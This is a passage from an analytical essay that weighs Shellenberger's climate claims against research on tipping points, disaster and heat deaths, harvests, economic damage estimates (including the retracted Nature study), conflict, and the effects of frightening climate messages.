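The retirement of SSP5-8.5 makes the biggest difference here. In that scenario, carbon dioxide came close to the threshold by 2100. In the new high scenario, emissions up to 2100 would raise the concentration only to about 910 ppm, even if the oceans and plants absorbed none of them. If they absorb half, as they do now, the concentration would be about 670 ppm, and emissions would have to continue at the same rate until around 2250 for it to reach 1,200 ppm. Carbon dioxide therefore seems unlikely to reach the cloud threshold this century unless the threshold is much lower than the simulations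 suggest.

### Cascades

One tipping point could also help trigger another. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic circulation, for example, which would leave more heat in the Southern Ocean, near the West Antarctic ice. The 2025 assessment covers 20 such interactions. Most make further tipping more likely, and the Atlantic circulation is involved in nine.

A few links between tipping points may reduce the risk of further tipping. Lenton and colleagues note that a change in the Atlantic circulation might help to stabilise the Amazon, and that meltwater from West Antarctica might help to stabilise the circulation. We can know that most links are harmful without knowing how strong they are, and nobody has a reliable probability for a whole chain of tipping points.

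Cascades that end in the loss of an ice sheet are also less dangerous in the near term, because they take centuries to have their full effect, however quickly they start. Cascades that end in disruption of the Atlantic circulation and the monsoons are more worrying for people alive today, because meltwater could disturb the circulation long before most of Greenland's ice had gone.

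## Whether growth and adaptation can outpace the damage

Shellenberger expects civilisation to survive mainly because people are getting richer, and richer people can protect themselves better. The evidence for this is strong for storms and floods, weaker for heat, harvests and war, and weakest for countries whose economies barely grow.

People also misunderstand one another because they compare the future with different baselines. Suppose better farming would double harvests by 2080, but warming makes them 20% smaller than they would otherwise have been. Farmers would still harvest 60% more than today, so one person could truthfully report a 20% loss and another a 60% gain.

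### Famines, storms and the death rate

Most figures for disaster deaths come from EM-DAT, a database maintained by researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium. *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (Gresser, 2023) uses it to give average yearly deaths for several decades. Dividing these averages by the world's population gives the average person's yearly risk of dying in a disaster.

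| Decade | Deaths a year | World population | Deaths a year per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | 2 billion | 26 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 4 billion | 2.5 |
| 2010s | 45,000 | About 7.4 billion | 0.6 |

An average person was more than 40 times as likely to die in a disaster in the 1920s as in the 2010s. Most of the improvement comes from the near-disappearance of famine. Droughts and the famines that followed them killed about 472,000 people a year in the 1920s, nine-tenths of all disaster deaths, and about 2,000 a year in the 2010s. All other disasters, including earthquakes, killed about 52,000 people a year in the 1920s and 43,000 in the 2010s. The death rate from these other disasters fell from 2.6 to 0.6 per 100,000, a drop of more than three-quarters, compared with 98% for all disasters together.

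The worst famines of the 1920s struck Soviet Russia and northern China, during or soon after civil wars. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024), attributes the decline of famine to both more productive farming and political change, since famines are rare in well-functioning democracies. In many countries, wealth grew alongside peace and better government, so the long record can't show how much growth would have achieved without them.

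Bangladesh sharply reduced its cyclone deaths before becoming rich. A cyclone killed 140,000 people there in 1991, while Amphan, one of the strongest storms ever recorded in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 there in 2020. Forecasts, evacuations and shelters account for most of the drop, and they cost far less than Dutch sea defences. The drop is therefore better evidence for adaptation than for growth. Ritchie also warns that deaths could rise again if governments invest too little in protection while warming speeds up.

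### Slower progress, and a gap that remains

Death tolls depend partly on how many people are in a storm's path. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, tried to remove this effect. They took 16,412 disasters between 1980 and 2016 from the records of the reinsurance company Munich Re and drew a circle around the centre of each. They then divided the deaths by the number of people living inside the circle, and the financial losses by the economic output there.

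Between the 1980s and 2007-2016, deaths per exposed person fell 6.5-fold and losses fell nearly fivefold. Shellenberger cites this result, fairly accurately, as a drop of 80 to 90%. He doesn't mention that most of the improvement came early, before progress levelled off. Formetta and Feyen found that extra income protects very poor people the most and makes less difference as countries get richer. At the end of the period, the death rate in poorer countries was still 4.4 times that in richer ones, and about nine times for windstorms and coastal floods.

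The pattern is similar for floods alone. Tanoue, Hirabayashi and Ikeuchi (2016), in *Global-scale river flood vulnerability in the last 50 years*, found that river floods killed more than one in a thousand exposed people only in countries with an income below $10,000 per person.

*Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (Teber, Sippel and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,061 disasters between 1990 and 2020. It measures development by region, using health, education and income, because a national average can hide a very poor province. The typical death rate fell by about 70% worldwide, but in the least developed regions the rates of harm fell only for floods. A person exposed to a storm there was about eight times as likely to die as someone in a very highly developed region, though the margin of error runs from two to 23 times.

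Their figures also support Shellenberger. In 1990 more than three-quarters of all exposed people lived in the least developed regions, and by 2020 only 14% did, largely because India and China had developed. Hazards also had to be stronger, on average, to cause a disaster in a developed region. But this shift did not happen in Africa, where the least developed regions suffered most of the recorded disasters throughout the period.

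Both research teams used medians, which describe the middle-ranked event. A median shows how typical disasters have changed, but it would be the same whether the year's worst flood killed a thousand people or a million. The fall in vulnerability is therefore good evidence about ordinary disasters but poor evidence about the extreme ones that concern people who fear a global catastrophe. The data also come from a period when the world had warmed by little more than a degree.

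### Heat and cold

Disaster records are least reliable for heat. The records that Formetta and Feyen used include only 231 heatwaves, but two of them, in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010, killed about 124,000 people. That is 15% of all the deaths in the database, and both struck countries that were far from poor. Heat usually kills through heart or lung disease, so doctors seldom record it as the cause, and statisticians have to estimate heat deaths by comparing total deaths with the number they would normally expect. Many poor countries lack the data to do this. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Deaths from natural disasters*, the records are too patchy to reveal trends.

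Cold still kills many more people than heat. *Global, regional, and national burden of mortality associated with non-optimal ambient temperatures* (Zhao et al., 2021) attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold and half a million to heat between 2000 and 2019. Over that period, cold's share of all deaths fell by more than heat's share rose. Warming may therefore have reduced temperature-related deaths so far, though better heating and health care could also explain some of the fall.

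To find out whether this will continue, Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, collected death records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's people. They estimated how many more people of each age die on very hot and very cold days, and how this varies with income and the usual climate. Then they applied the results to 24,378 regions covering the world.

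"Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits" projects that climate change will cause 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2100 under the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. This figure subtracts the deaths that milder winters prevent and assumes that people will get richer and adapt to the heat. Without that growth and adaptation, the estimate would be about three times as high, so Shellenberger is right that they could prevent most of the deaths.

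In a world of ten billion people, the remaining 73 deaths per 100,000 would still amount to 7.3 million a year. That rate is about the same as today's death rate from all cancers and nearly three times the death rate from disasters in the 1920s, the worst decade on record. The comparison with disasters is rough, because heat mostly kills old people, who lose fewer years of life than the children who died in famines. But it shows that recorded disaster deaths could keep falling while climate change killed millions.

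The estimate is uncertain, with half of the likely outcomes between 6 and 101 deaths per 100,000. It also depends on a scenario that researchers now consider implausible. Less warming would reduce the damage more than proportionally, because each extra degree does more harm in a hotter world. However, Carleton and colleagues inferred the benefit of income by comparing richer places with poorer ones. If something else protects the richer places, such as better hospitals that growth doesn't automatically bring, growth will save fewer lives than they project.

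The averages hide large differences between places. Under the same scenario, the death rate would rise by 17% in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and fall by 15% in Berlin. The Climate Impact Lab, the research group that produced these estimates, released new projections for 2050 in March 2026. According to its *Climate change is projected to cause ten times more people to die*, about ten times as many people will die from heat in poor countries as in rich ones. Burkina Faso and Kuwait have similar climates, but Burkina Faso would have twice as many heat deaths.

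Semafor's *Heat-related deaths in Africa projected to rise* (2026) reported that deaths from temperature would exceed those from stroke in Burkina Faso, Mauritania and Niger. Dawn's *Pakistan's cities to account for most heat-related deaths by 2050* (2026) gave a net increase for Pakistan of 51 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 190,000 extra deaths a year if the population reaches 370 million. Eco-Business' *Heat inequality* reported that warming would save lives in colder regions such as Scandinavia. Subtracting the lives saved from the added deaths gives a correct world total, but people in Karachi don't benefit from lives saved in Norway.

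Air conditioning could prevent many of these deaths, but the people who need it most may not get it. In July 2026 the same group projected that electricity use for cooling would grow seven times more in middle-income countries than in low-income ones (Eos, *A changing climate will lead to more AC in wealthier countries*, 2026).

### Better off but no less sensitive

If adaptation were working everywhere, a hot year should do less harm today than an equally hot year did decades ago. *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the effect of a given change in the weather has shrunk for 21 outcomes, including crop yields, deaths, crime and economic output, using at least 20 years of data for each.

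"Are We Adapting to Climate Change?" found that sensitivity to climate extremes had shrunk for six of the 21 outcomes it studied, including American maize yields and deaths in the European Union. Sensitivity had grown for five, including Brazilian maize and soybean yields and civil conflict in Africa. The other ten showed no clear change, which could mean nothing had changed or that the data were too noisy to tell. Some of the improvements had also slowed or begun to reverse.

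The Breakthrough Institute's *No, Our Adaptation to Global Warming Is Not Largely Fictional* objects that crop yields have risen and death rates from disasters, malnutrition and extreme temperatures have fallen while the world warmed. The essay *Economic development is key to addressing climate change* makes the same case with the example of Brazil, where cereal yields more than tripled in fifty years even though they may have become more sensitive to the climate.

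Both findings can be true. Imagine a Brazilian farmer who used to harvest one tonne from a field and lost 10% of it in a hot year. Her granddaughter harvests three tonnes and loses 15%. In a hot year the grandmother was left with 0.9 tonnes and the granddaughter has 2.55, so the family is much better off. But the granddaughter loses 0.45 tonnes to the heat, more than four times her grandmother's loss. The higher yield makes it easier for her to feed her children, but her crop's greater sensitivity to heat increases what she stands to lose from further warming, and Burke and colleagues give little reason to assume that this loss will shrink by itself.

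### Harvests

The most reassuring forecasts for food come from studies that include population, income and technology as well as climate. In the FAO projections that Shellenberger cites, output keeps rising to 2050. *A meta-analysis of projected global food demand* (van Dijk et al., 2021) reviewed 57 such studies and found that, without climate change, demand for food would rise by 35 to 56% between 2010 and 2050. The number of people at risk of hunger could fall by as much as 91% or rise by 8%, depending mostly on how societies develop.

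Including climate change did not alter the best case, but it worsened the worst case from an 8% rise in hunger to a 30% rise. The overall difference was not statistically significant. In these studies, economic and social development matters more than climate up to 2050, much as Shellenberger says. The harm from climate change is mainly in the pessimistic scenarios, where poverty and rapid population growth already leave many people short of food.

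Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, estimated how much warming lowers crop yields after farmers adapt. Earlier researchers had often assumed either perfect adaptation or none. Hultgren and colleagues instead measured actual adaptation, using data on six staple crops from 12,658 regions. Farmers in hot places have already changed their crop varieties, planting dates and irrigation, so comparing them with farmers elsewhere shows how much these changes help.

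Each degree of global warming cuts food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. By 2100, adaptation and rising incomes would prevent only about a third of the losses under high emissions, leaving yields about 24% lower, and about an eighth under moderate emissions, leaving them about 11% lower. Unlike heat deaths, many of these losses would fall on rich farming regions such as the American Midwest, where the climate is now close to ideal and farmers have had little reason to adapt.

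These percentages compare future harvests with those in a world without further warming, not with today's harvests. The world's population will probably grow by about a quarter by 2100. To keep the same harvest per person on the same land despite a 24% loss, farmers would have to find other ways to raise yields by about 63% (1.63 × 0.76 ≈ 1.24), or roughly 0.65% a year for 75 years. Cereal yields have about tripled since 1961, or grown by nearly 2% a year, so the target looks achievable even under a scenario that is now implausible.

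Climate change slows such progress and makes it more necessary. *Anthropogenic climate change has slowed global agricultural productivity growth* (Ortiz-Bobea et al., 2021) estimated that it has made farm productivity about 21% lower than it would have been, equivalent to losing seven years of progress since 1961. People did not notice a decline because productivity was still rising.

Averages over decades are also a poor guide to single bad years. Kemp and colleagues cited an 86% yearly chance of a large maize shortfall at four degrees. That figure comes from *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar and colleagues, 2018), which assumed that breeders would not develop more heat-tolerant maize. The result is a good reason to invest in new varieties, but it doesn't reliably predict how often markets will run short.

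Gaupp and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure under 1.5 and 2 °C global warming*, estimated the risk of bad maize weather hitting several of five major farming regions at once. They put it at 6% in the recent past, 40% at 1.5 degrees of warming and 54% at 2 degrees. The world is now close to 1.5 degrees, yet global maize harvests have continued to set records, so weather that counts as a failure in a model evidently need not cause a world shortage.

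Models may also understate the danger. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated in climate and crop model projections* (Kornhuber et al., 2023) examines large meanders in the jet stream, the band of fast winds that steers weather around the northern hemisphere. These meanders can bring heat and drought to several farming regions in the same summer. Climate models simulate the winds well but underestimate the severity of the resulting weather and crop damage.

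When several countries have a bad harvest at once, the harm depends on how governments respond. Russia banned grain exports in 2010 after heat and drought destroyed about a third of its grain harvest, and world wheat prices jumped. A rich country can pay more for bread, and economic growth would let many poor families do the same. But a family that already spends half its income on food has no room for higher prices, however high the average world harvest is.

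### What a percentage of income means

Economists' estimates of climate damage sound very different when stated as lost income than when stated as slower income growth. Suppose that without warming, income per head would grow by 1.5% a year for 75 years.

| Effect of warming | Income per head after 75 years, as a multiple of today's | Loss compared with no warming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | None |
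| Income 5% lower in the final year | 2.90 | 5% |
| Income 25% lower in the final year | 2.29 | 25% |
| Growth lower by 0.28 percentage points a year | 2.48 | 19% |
| Growth lower by 1 percentage point a year | 1.45 | 52% |

A 25% loss would be a disaster by the standards of any recession, but in this example people would still be more than twice as rich as today. If warming took a full percentage point off growth each year, which is an extreme assumption, income would rise by only about 45% in 75 years. Carleton and Hsiang (2016), in *Social and economic impacts of climate*, put the slowdown at about 0.28 points a year.

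The lower estimates mostly come from bottom-up models. Economists estimate how much harm each degree of warming does, one kind of harm at a time, then put a price on it and add up the results in a model of the economy. *Dependence of economic impacts of climate change on anthropogenically directed pathways* (Takakura and colleagues, 2019) includes nine kinds of harm, among them flooding, undernourishment, heat deaths and lost working time. In models like this one, four degrees of warming does damage worth about 5% of world output, close to the 4.5% that Shellenberger took from an older IPCC report.

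These totals include a price for death and illness, so they measure more than lost production. But they omit what economists could not price, such as war and most tipping points. They also generally assume that the economy keeps growing despite the damage. A bottom-up estimate is therefore more likely too low than too high, though nobody knows by how much.

In statistical studies, economists look at how countries' total output has changed in unusually hot or cool years and use the pattern to predict the effect of lasting warming. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, found that economies do best at an average temperature of about 13 degrees. They projected that warming under RCP8.5 would make world income about 23% lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be. This method captures harms that nobody thought to list, but it predicts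 the effects of lasting warming from those of single hot years, and people can prepare for a hotter century in ways that they can't for one unexpectedly hot summer.

Much depends on whether an economy catches up after a hot year. Suppose that extreme heat cuts output by 1% and that every year from now on is equally hot. If the heat lowers only the level of output, the economy after fifty years will be 1% smaller than it would have been without the heat. If each hot year instead takes a percentage point off growth and the economy never catches up, it will be almost 40% smaller. Researchers can't easily tell which is happening from a few decades of data.

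*The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) tested 800 versions of these statistical models. Models in which temperature affects GDP growth gave results for 2100 ranging from a loss of 84% of GDP to a gain of 359%. Among models in which temperature affects only the level of GDP, the best gave losses of 1 to 3%. The largest estimates of damage therefore depend on the assumption that temperature affects growth, which the data neither confirm nor rule out.

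*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) found much larger damage than earlier studies, which had compared countries with one another in the same year. That comparison cancels out anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead looked at years when the whole planet was unusually warm, which they argued bring more extreme weather than a warm year in a single country. They first estimated that one degree of global warming lowers world output by 12%, and in a later version raised the estimate to more than 20%.

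The weakness of this approach is that it can draw on only one planet and about sixty years of good data. A few oil crises or financial crashes that happened to follow warm years could distort the result, although Bilal and Känzig tried to correct for them. Under current policies, the world would warm by about another 1.5 degrees by 2100. At 20% a degree, that would lower income by about 28%, but people in the example above would still be about 2.2 times as rich as today.

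### The study that *Nature* retracted

*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which Johan Rockström directs, made the most widely reported of the high estimates. It projected that climate change would make incomes 19% lower within 26 years than they would otherwise be, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. As the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* explains, central banks used the paper to update the scenarios they use to test the financial system.

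In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper. The first was by Solomon Hsiang, who takes climate damage seriously and co-wrote the 2015 estimate of 23%, and two colleagues. They noted that the paper's method implied a 62% loss by 2100, about three times what similar studies had found. Without the data from Uzbekistan, the estimate was similar to the others, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

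The explanation was a currency conversion error. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for price differences. Figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, which created a false jump in the size of the economy. The model treated this jump as real growth and attributed part of it to the weather.

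Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, wrote the second critique, which addressed a different problem. Neighbouring regions share much of their weather and economic fortunes, so ten of them don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Kotz and colleagues had not properly allowed for this, which made their results look more certain than they were.

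The authors corrected the data and changed the method. The central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11-29% to 6-31%. *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) states that they planned to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection, because regions far apart can also share an economic zone. He thinks the results are not statistically significant once the uncertainty is properly counted.

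The retraction removes this estimate as evidence for enormous losses, but it doesn't show that losses will be small. The 2015 study and Bilal and Känzig's used different data from the retracted study. Even the 62% loss would have left people in the example above about 16% richer than today. No prominent model projects that the average person will be poorer in 2100 than now. But the models omit the wars and failures of government that might cause an economic collapse, so they could hardly predict one.

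The estimates also depend on one another, which a single percentage doesn't show. Carleton and colleagues project 73 extra deaths per 100,000, rather than more, partly because they expect people to be much richer. If warming slowed growth substantially, people could afford less protection and more of them would die. Growth can therefore outpace the damage only if the damage doesn't slow it too much, and economists are least certain about how large that effect will be.

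### Climate and armed conflict

Shellenberger quotes a 2019 study on conflict, *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, by Mach and colleagues. They interviewed eleven leading researchers, some of whom had disagreed in print for years, and asked each for numerical estimates. The researchers' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They ranked poverty, weak government, inequality and a recent history of violence well above climate.

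Shellenberger reports this part correctly but leaves out the researchers' estimates of future risk. They gave a 13% chance that climate change would substantially increase the risk of conflict at two degrees of warming, and a 26% chance at four. On these figures a large increase is unlikely, but a one-in-four chance is serious. The estimates are expert judgements about civil wars, so they don't apply to a war between nuclear powers, which Halstead considered the main indirect danger.

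The experts had long disagreed about how climate affects conflict. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined 60 studies and found that an unusually hot or extreme spell typically raised conflict between groups by about 14%. *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug and colleagues, 2014) replied that the studies covered such different times, places and kinds of violence that an average of them meant little. *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams and colleagues, 2018) added that researchers often choose places where it is easy to work and tend to study places where there is already fighting, which makes it hard to learn how often drought passes peacefully.

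Later findings have not settled the question. In 2022 the IPCC concluded that climate has so far had a weak influence on violence within countries compared with economic and political causes, but that extremes such as drought will increasingly affect it as warming continues. Burke and colleagues found that civil conflict in Africa had become more sensitive to temperature over time, although many African economies had grown. If that result holds up, it is a clear reason not to assume that development automatically reduces every kind of climate risk.

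War also destroys the growth that would otherwise protect people. A country with well-paid jobs and a working government is less likely to fall into civil war over a failed harvest. A civil war leaves a country with fewer such jobs and a weaker government when the next drought comes.

### Countries that do not grow

The examples with 1.5% growth describe a world average. If income per head grows by less than about 0.4% a year, a 25% loss after 75 years leaves people poorer than they are now. With no growth, even a 5% loss leaves them poorer. In some countries, such as Madagascar, the Central African Republic and the Congo, average incomes are lower today than they were around 1960.

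Burke, Hsiang and Miguel projected that, under high emissions and fast economic growth, 5% of countries would be poorer in 2100 than today. With the same emissions and slow growth, the share rose to 43%. World income increased in both cases. Whether climate change could make people worse off than they are now therefore depends on which country they live in and how fast it grows.

A growing national economy may not help everyone in it. By Shellenberger's own figures, the Congo's economy grew from $7.4 billion in 2001 to $38 billion in 2017. Income was still only $561 per person, and he reports that many people suspect officials stole much of the money. Bernadette, the farmer whose sweet potatoes the baboons ate, had lived through most of that growth.

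The World Bank researchers Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025) found in *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards* that about one person in five is both exposed to floods, droughts, cyclones or heatwaves and too poor or isolated to cope with them. Disasters can also keep people in this group. Teber and colleagues note that a region hit often enough may spend its resources on recovery and never develop, leaving it just as vulnerable to the next disaster.

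These people need protection before their countries become as rich as the Netherlands. Bangladesh cut its cyclone deaths by well over 99% while it was still poor, so some protection can come before wealth. About a third of the world's people, mostly in the poorest countries, still have no early warning system, according to figures Ritchie cites in Our World in Data. But sirens and shelters won't save a harvest or cool a house in Niger, and nobody has yet found an equally cheap substitute for growth in protecting people from crop failure and heat.

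## What frightening climate messages do to people

Shellenberger says that alarm frightens children and has failed to cut emissions, while many activists hope that fear will make people act. Researchers have studied such claims with experiments and surveys. In an experiment, they show some people a frightening message and compare them with people who saw something else. They can then measure what the message caused, but usually only in the next few minutes. In a survey, they ask people about feelings that may have built up over years, but they can't tell from the answers what caused those feelings.

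### Why fear might work, and why it might not

People act on dangers they take seriously, so fear of climate change might lead them to vote, protest or use less energy. But fear is unpleasant, and people can relieve it without reducing the danger by avoiding the news, deciding that nothing can be done, or concluding that the warnings are exaggerated.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when each reaction occurs. In the model, people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both, which psychologists call high efficacy, try to control the danger. Those with low efficacy try to control their fear instead, often by denying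 the danger or putting it out of their minds.

A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can quit and expect to benefit personally. Someone who gives up flying because of a frightening climate film bears the whole burden and makes no noticeable difference to the temperature. For climate change, the most important belief may therefore be collective efficacy, the belief that people can achieve something by acting together.

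*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of experiments on frightening messages involving more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the average person who saw one would score higher than about 61% of those who didn't. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

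Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were more sceptical. They considered only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people actually did. In the handful that qualified, greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

Most of this research is about health, where people can usually protect themselves. It is good evidence that frightening messages can work, but it can't show that they work for a problem nobody can solve alone.

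### Pictures, icons and a just world

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports the research that critics of climate alarm cite most often. In one of its two studies, small groups in Britain looked at pictures connected with climate change and discussed how the pictures made them feel. In the other, people responded to climate "icons", such as polar bears. Pictures of disaster made climate change seem important but left people feeling that they could do little about it. Pictures of ordinary actions, such as cycling, made people feel more capable.

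O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole concluded that fear attracts attention but is generally a poor way to get people personally involved. Their results fit Witte's theory well. But their studies mainly recorded how people felt about the pictures, which is weak evidence of what they would later do. Bhowmik and colleagues cited O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole when warning that research on climate catastrophe could cause hopelessness and inaction, so their warning rests partly on these small studies.

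In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) suggested that dire messages could make people doubt climate change. Many people believe that the world is basically just and that people get what they deserve. A disaster that kills innocent children conflicts with this belief, and one way to resolve the conflict is to decide that the disaster isn't real.

They tested this idea on 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, after measuring how strongly each one believed in a just world. Each student read an article that began with the same facts about global warming, then described either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the version about consequences increased scepticism and the version about solutions reduced it.

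In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that presented the world as either just or unjust, then watched videos about the harm that warming could do to children. Those whose sentences presented the world as just became more sceptical about warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, quoted Willer's view that most people could overcome their scepticism if scientists used less apocalyptic language and offered solutions. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 142 people. With about 48 students in each group, an experiment will usually miss any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. Recent large studies of climate messages often find effects on belief of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and reliably detecting an effect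 that small takes about 1,600 people in each group.

Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues said the original experiments were too small and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. They also noted that public opinion had changed since those experiments.

If the original result is right, it supports adding solutions to a warning more than it supports leaving the warning out. Both groups of students in the first experiment read frightening facts, and only one group also read about solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that people should avoid such facts.

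### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The largest test so far is much harder to dismiss as a fluke. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, chosen from other researchers' suggestions. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to arouse negative emotions. Others included writing a letter for a child to read in the future and making climate change feel less distant.

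The experiment included 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eleven treatments or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Each group had about 5,000 people. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. The tip was that eating no meat or dairy at two of three daily meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%.

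Finally, participants could fund real trees by doing a dull task. They searched through numbers for certain combinations, and each page they completed funded one tree, up to eight. The researchers included the task because it is easier to say you support the environment than to spend time helping it.

| Outcome | Average level | Most effective treatment | Gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | 85.7 | Making it feel closer: up 2.3 points | No decrease on average |
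| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | 72.2 | Letter to a child: up 2.6 points | No decrease on average, but lower support among doubters |
| Willingness to share the tip | 57% | Gloomy message: up 12.1% | Up 12.1% |
| Trees earned (0 to 8) | 5.2 | None beat the control group | Fewer trees |

Whether the gloomy message worked depends on the outcome measured. Of the eleven messages, it was the best at getting people to share the tip but among the worst at getting them to plant trees. It increased willingness to share even among people who mostly doubted climate change.

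The drop in tree planting may have little to do with gloom. The treatments that reduced it took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. Writing a hopeful letter to a child also reduced planting, as did an appeal to work together. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other treatments appeared to increase planting, though some of the reductions remained. They suggested that vivid warnings might make planting a few trees feel futile, but the experiment can't separate that effect from fatigue.

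The gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, below about 65 on the 100-point scale. Few participants were that doubtful, so average support did not fall. But the result is worrying because campaigners most need to persuade these people, and it lends some support to Feinberg and Willer's suspicion that dire messages can backfire.

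In the paper, the researchers write that their results support both sides of the argument about doom and gloom. But in an essay published by Resilience, members of the team say that there are "very serious downsides to doomerism". The paper is the better guide, because the gloomy message did not reduce average belief or policy support, and the reason for the drop in tree planting is unclear.

### Fear against hope

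A newer experiment comes closer to the actions activists want. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 treatments on 31,324 Americans. They measured public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to join a march. They also measured political and financial advocacy by letting people write a letter to their political representative, which the researchers delivered, or give real money to a climate organisation.

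One treatment paired a threat with solutions, which is the standard advice from research on fear. It warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes and droughts that would "wreak havoc on food supplies", and said children and the poor would suffer most. People then wrote about whether climate action would make the world fairer.

It did less well than a treatment that described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and help them form friendships. That treatment raised the public advocacy score by 10 percentage points and the political advocacy score by 6. In follow-up experiments, the belief that action works and the positive emotion did better together than either did alone.

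This is good evidence that an encouraging message can work better than a frightening one, but it isn't a clean comparison of hope with fear because the two treatments also used different examples and writing prompts. Some of the best results came from a treatment that aimed to create a sense of loss by describing pollution and warming as spoiling America's sacred natural places. It increased average donations by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, more than any other treatment, and also increased financial advocacy among Republicans.

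In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments on three well-known messaging strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that any of them was persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

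The treatment that raised donations most in the study by Goldwert and colleagues also required people to write about their feelings, which may have made it more engaging than a short text. Even so, the difference between the two studies is a reason not to rely on either one alone.

Voelkel and colleagues found that the effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans. This weakens the general idea that messages persuading one political group will repel the other. It doesn't directly contradict the backfire that Vlasceanu and colleagues found, because that involved one message and people in many countries who doubted climate change.

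Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that telling people scientists agree humans are causing climate change had the strongest effect on belief that the world has warmed. Even this message, which doesn't predict an apocalypse, moved belief by only a few points.

### "Crisis", "emergency" and "global boiling"

Much of the public argument is about word choice. In 2019, *The Guardian* decided to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". Experiments suggest that such changes make little difference to readers.

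Grist reported on an early experiment in which the terms "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not affect people's emotions, their support for policy or their belief that action could help. In a later survey of 5,137 Americans, described in The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024), these terms did not increase urgency or willingness to act. Respondents were more familiar with "climate change" and "global warming" than with the other two terms, and more concerned about them.

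*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that compared terms including "global boiling", which António Guterres had used. In one study 74% of people were willing to act, and in the other 57% were. The choice of term had no effect on willingness in either study.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also learned that 88% of the IPCC authors in a survey considered climate change a crisis. Both messages corrected people's misconceptions about what scientists think and slightly increased their belief in climate change. Neither directly increased support for public action, and adding the crisis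 finding gave no extra benefit.

These results are evidence against both the hope that stronger words will make people more concerned and the fear that they will put people off. But they concern the words "crisis" and "emergency", not the claims that climate change is an existential threat or that billions of people will die. Someone unmoved by the word "crisis" might react very differently to being told that their children will not grow old.

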